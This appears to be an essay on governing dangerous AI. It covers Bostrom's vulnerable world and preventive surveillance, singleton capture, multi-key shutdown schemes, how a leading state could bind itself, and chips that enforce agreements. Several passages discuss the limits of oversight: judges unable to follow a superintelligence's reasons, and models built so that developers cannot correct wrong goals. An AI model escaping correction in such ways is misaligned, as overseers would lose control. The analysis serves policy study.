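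Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a reason to accept such an authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial and some have been mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning physics research would only delay the spread of the secret, because other scientists would work it out, and no government could collect all the glass. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

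Threats of punishment would not protect everyone else. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. States would have to stop them before they acted, which he calls preventive policing. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings as they arrive. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

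Policing at home would not be enough if one state refused to do it, or if states themselves had reasons to use the technology. Bostrom therefore adds global governance, by which he means a reliable way to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. He suggests that a race to superintelligence could create this kind of problem. For this purpose alone, he writes, a superpower that could impose order on the other states in an emergency would be enough.

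Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, and whether these powers would be desirable overall. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

How far Bostrom's argument applies to AI depends on how many people could build a dangerous system. As long as training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, an enforcer has to watch data centres and chip factories, not private homes. If better methods reduced the requirement to a few chips, the enforcer would need something closer to the wearable surveillance tags Bostrom describes. An early halt could therefore work with a much weaker enforcer than a late one, provided it also slowed research that reduces the number of chips needed.

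### Tyranny, error and capture

Bostrom himself raises several objections to a singleton. A country with a ruinous economic system may lose people to emigration, fall behind its neighbours, or reform after seeing how much better they live. A singleton has no neighbours, so nobody outside could correct its mistakes. An ideology or interest group might also capture it, forbid any experiment that could show a better way to govern, and, with good enough surveillance, stay in power for ever.

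Even a small annual risk of permanent capture adds up. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63%, and at 0.1% it is still about 10%. But the risk of catastrophe without an authority accumulates in the same way, so the comparison depends on two annual risks that nobody can measure. An authority that lasted ten years would have much less time to be captured, provided it did give up its powers at the end.

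Bostrom argues against waiting to create such powers until the danger is obvious, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

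Citizens of the enforcing state have reasons to worry too. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If obedient AI did the work of all three, the few people who controlled it could ignore everyone else. Elections and courts might continue, but nobody could make the rulers respect election results or court rulings.

Oversight would be harder still if the enforcer relied on a superintelligence to decide which projects were dangerous. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of governance have always assumed that rulers and the ruled have comparable mental abilities. A court can hold an official to account because the judges can understand what the official did. If the judges could not follow the superintelligence's reasons, they might be unable to tell a sound decision from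 an abuse.

Trying to create a singleton could also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Zweibelson (2023) writes in *The Singleton Paradox* that an AI singleton could free the world from war or trigger a catastrophic new one.

### Dividing the power

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection from both the unrestrained violence of anarchy and the unrestrained ruler of a hierarchy. His alternative is "negarchy", an order in which members restrain one another and none can command the rest. His main example is the American union before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight one another but kept their own militias, so the central government could not easily coerce them. Divided power is not always stable, however, and that union ended in a war over slavery.

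Under this arrangement, an AI enforcer could act only if several parties agreed. Bostrom suggests a similar safeguard for surveillance. The system would run only with the permission of several independent parties and would give each official only the information their job requires.

How many parties should have to agree before data centres can be shut down? Suppose three parties each hold a key to the shutdown system. Using invented figures, each has a 90% chance of turning its key against a real violation and a 5% chance of turning it for an abusive purpose, independently of the others.

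| Keys required | Chance of stopping a real violation | Chance that an abusive shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **One of three** | 99.9% | 14% |
| **Two of three** | 97% | 0.7% |
| **All three** | 73% | 0.01% |

Requiring two keys prevents most abuse with little downside. Requiring all three prevents almost all abuse but lets more than a quarter of real violations continue. The vetoes in the MIRI draft have this weakness. The benefit depends on the key-holders being independent. If a dominant state could bribe or threaten the other two, three keys would protect people little better than one. With only two powers near the frontier, it is hard to think of a third key-holder that both would trust and neither could intimidate.

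Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes avoiding a singleton by extending to AI systems the voluntary cooperation that people already practise. This creates no ruler who could become a tyrant, but it cannot stop a developer who refuses to take part.

### How a leading state could bind itself

A leading state might keep its power undivided and try to convince others that it will not abuse that power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The aim is to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely, not to halt the race, but a state that enforced a halt would need the same kind of credibility.

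They describe two obstacles. First, a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial to a country whose AI has made it far richer and stronger. Second, intentions may change when new leaders take over, and great power may tempt even those who meant to be restrained.

Spending money to prove good intentions does not help. A state that planned to trample its rivals would gain even more from avoiding an early attack than a state that did not, so it would spend the same amount and wait. A public promise works only if breaking it would hurt the state more than trampling its rivals would benefit it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have few ways to do so.

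A rival has less reason to fight now if it doubts that AI can make any state dominant, or that America would be that state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 40 if it fought now. It does better to wait as long as it thinks the chance of being trampled is below 40%. If it sees a 50% chance that AI can make any state dominant, a 60% chance that the dominant state would be America, and an 80% chance that a dominant America would trample it, the overall chance is 24%, so it waits. If it were certain that AI would make America dominant, the chance would be 80%, and American reassurance would have to cut that by more than half to persuade it to wait.

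Patell and Guest think that several modest measures together might provide some of this reassurance. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over the use of force. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how they intend their models to behave. The wording of any law would matter. A 2014 war powers bill that never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

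They also consider stronger measures, most of which depend on technology that does not yet exist:

| Measure | How it would bind the leader | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Escrow** | A third party holds valuable assets, which the leader loses if it breaks its promise | Assets worth more than the gain from trampling, and a holder the leader cannot rob |
| **Active shields** | Weapons fire only after an enemy has attacked | Sensors that neither side can fool, and few weapons without the lock |
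| **Automatic degradation** | A first strike disables the leader's own data centres, weapons or financial systems | A trigger that an enemy cannot set off falsely |
| **AI that refuses** | No American model will help to trample another country | Reliable control of what models do, and proof that there are no secret ones |

Existing precedents are weaker than these measures. Electronic locks on American nuclear weapons stop an individual officer from firing them without authorisation, but they don't restrain the armed forces as a whole. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included sanctions that would return automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise, but they targeted a much weaker state than the United States. Simpler locks may be more practical. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory needs only a way to track its location, while an active shield needs a way to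 determine whether its owner is under attack.

A model that would not oppress anyone itself could still help build a successor that would. To prevent this, each generation would have to ensure that the next had the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that developers would then be unable to correct a model whose goals had turned out to be wrong, and that somebody could use the same technique to lock in malicious principles. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such drastic measures today.

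### Chips that enforce an agreement

Limits built into the hardware would depend less on the leader's goodwill. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip. This processor could report what the chip had done and block uses that broke an agreed rule, and a protective casing could disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The same rules could bind the leader and its rivals. Patell and Guest note that the technology might take several years to develop.

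A state would accept such a chip only if it trusted the design. Engineers from rival countries could design the processor together and justify every choice to one another, or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. The extra security might raise the added cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. The two-processor design would apply Deudney's idea of divided power to hardware, because if one bloc tried to exploit a secret flaw in its own processor, the other bloc's processor would block it. But if one bloc supplied the only processor, hidden flaws might let it restrict the other's chips in ways that nobody had agreed to.

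Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, keep a register of chips without the extra processor, and test a sample of finished chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. A spy who needed only one altered chip to steal a model would have a 0.1% chance of being caught. Testing samples would be much better at preventing secret training than at preventing theft, because secret training would require many altered chips.

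### A promise from a state two years ahead

Suppose a state has a two-year lead. It offers its rivals a fifth of the economic benefits of its AI and the right to inspect its data centres if they stop training frontier models. If they accept and it keeps training its own, its lead will have grown to five years by the end of the third year. The rivals could answer a broken promise by resuming their own work, but this threat would weaken every year. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow.

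A financial guarantee would soon become too small. Suppose that the leader would gain 20 by breaking its promise at the start and that this gain triples every year. If a third party held assets worth 100 as the guarantee, the leader would have reason to keep its promise for about a year and a half. Doubling the assets to 200 would add less than eight months.

Chips would make a better guarantee than money. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the agreement required the leader to keep half of its chips abroad, the guarantee would grow with its AI industry. But the leader would need protection from the host, which could seize the chips without cause or steal the models on them. The guarantee would also weaken if the leader learned to manage with the half it kept at home, which it might.

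The benefits and the inspections alone would not bind the leader. It could stop the payments at any time, and inspectors who saw it preparing to break its promise could only warn the rivals. The warning would be useful as long as the rivals could still respond. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, the rivals could respond, and they would need the promise to protect their prosperity and influence more than their survival. If he is wrong, they would be relying on the leader's goodwill.

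The surest way to keep the promise binding is to stop the lead from growing. If the leader halted too, it would stay two years ahead, and its rivals could resume from roughly where they had stopped. Chips containing processors from both sides could enforce the limit in both the leader's data centres and its rivals'. The leader would have to install them while it still needed its rivals' consent, and it would give up the chance of dominance that made it a powerful enforcer. Patell and Guest point out that reassurance only has to hold until the strategic situation changes, for example because the rivals have caught up.
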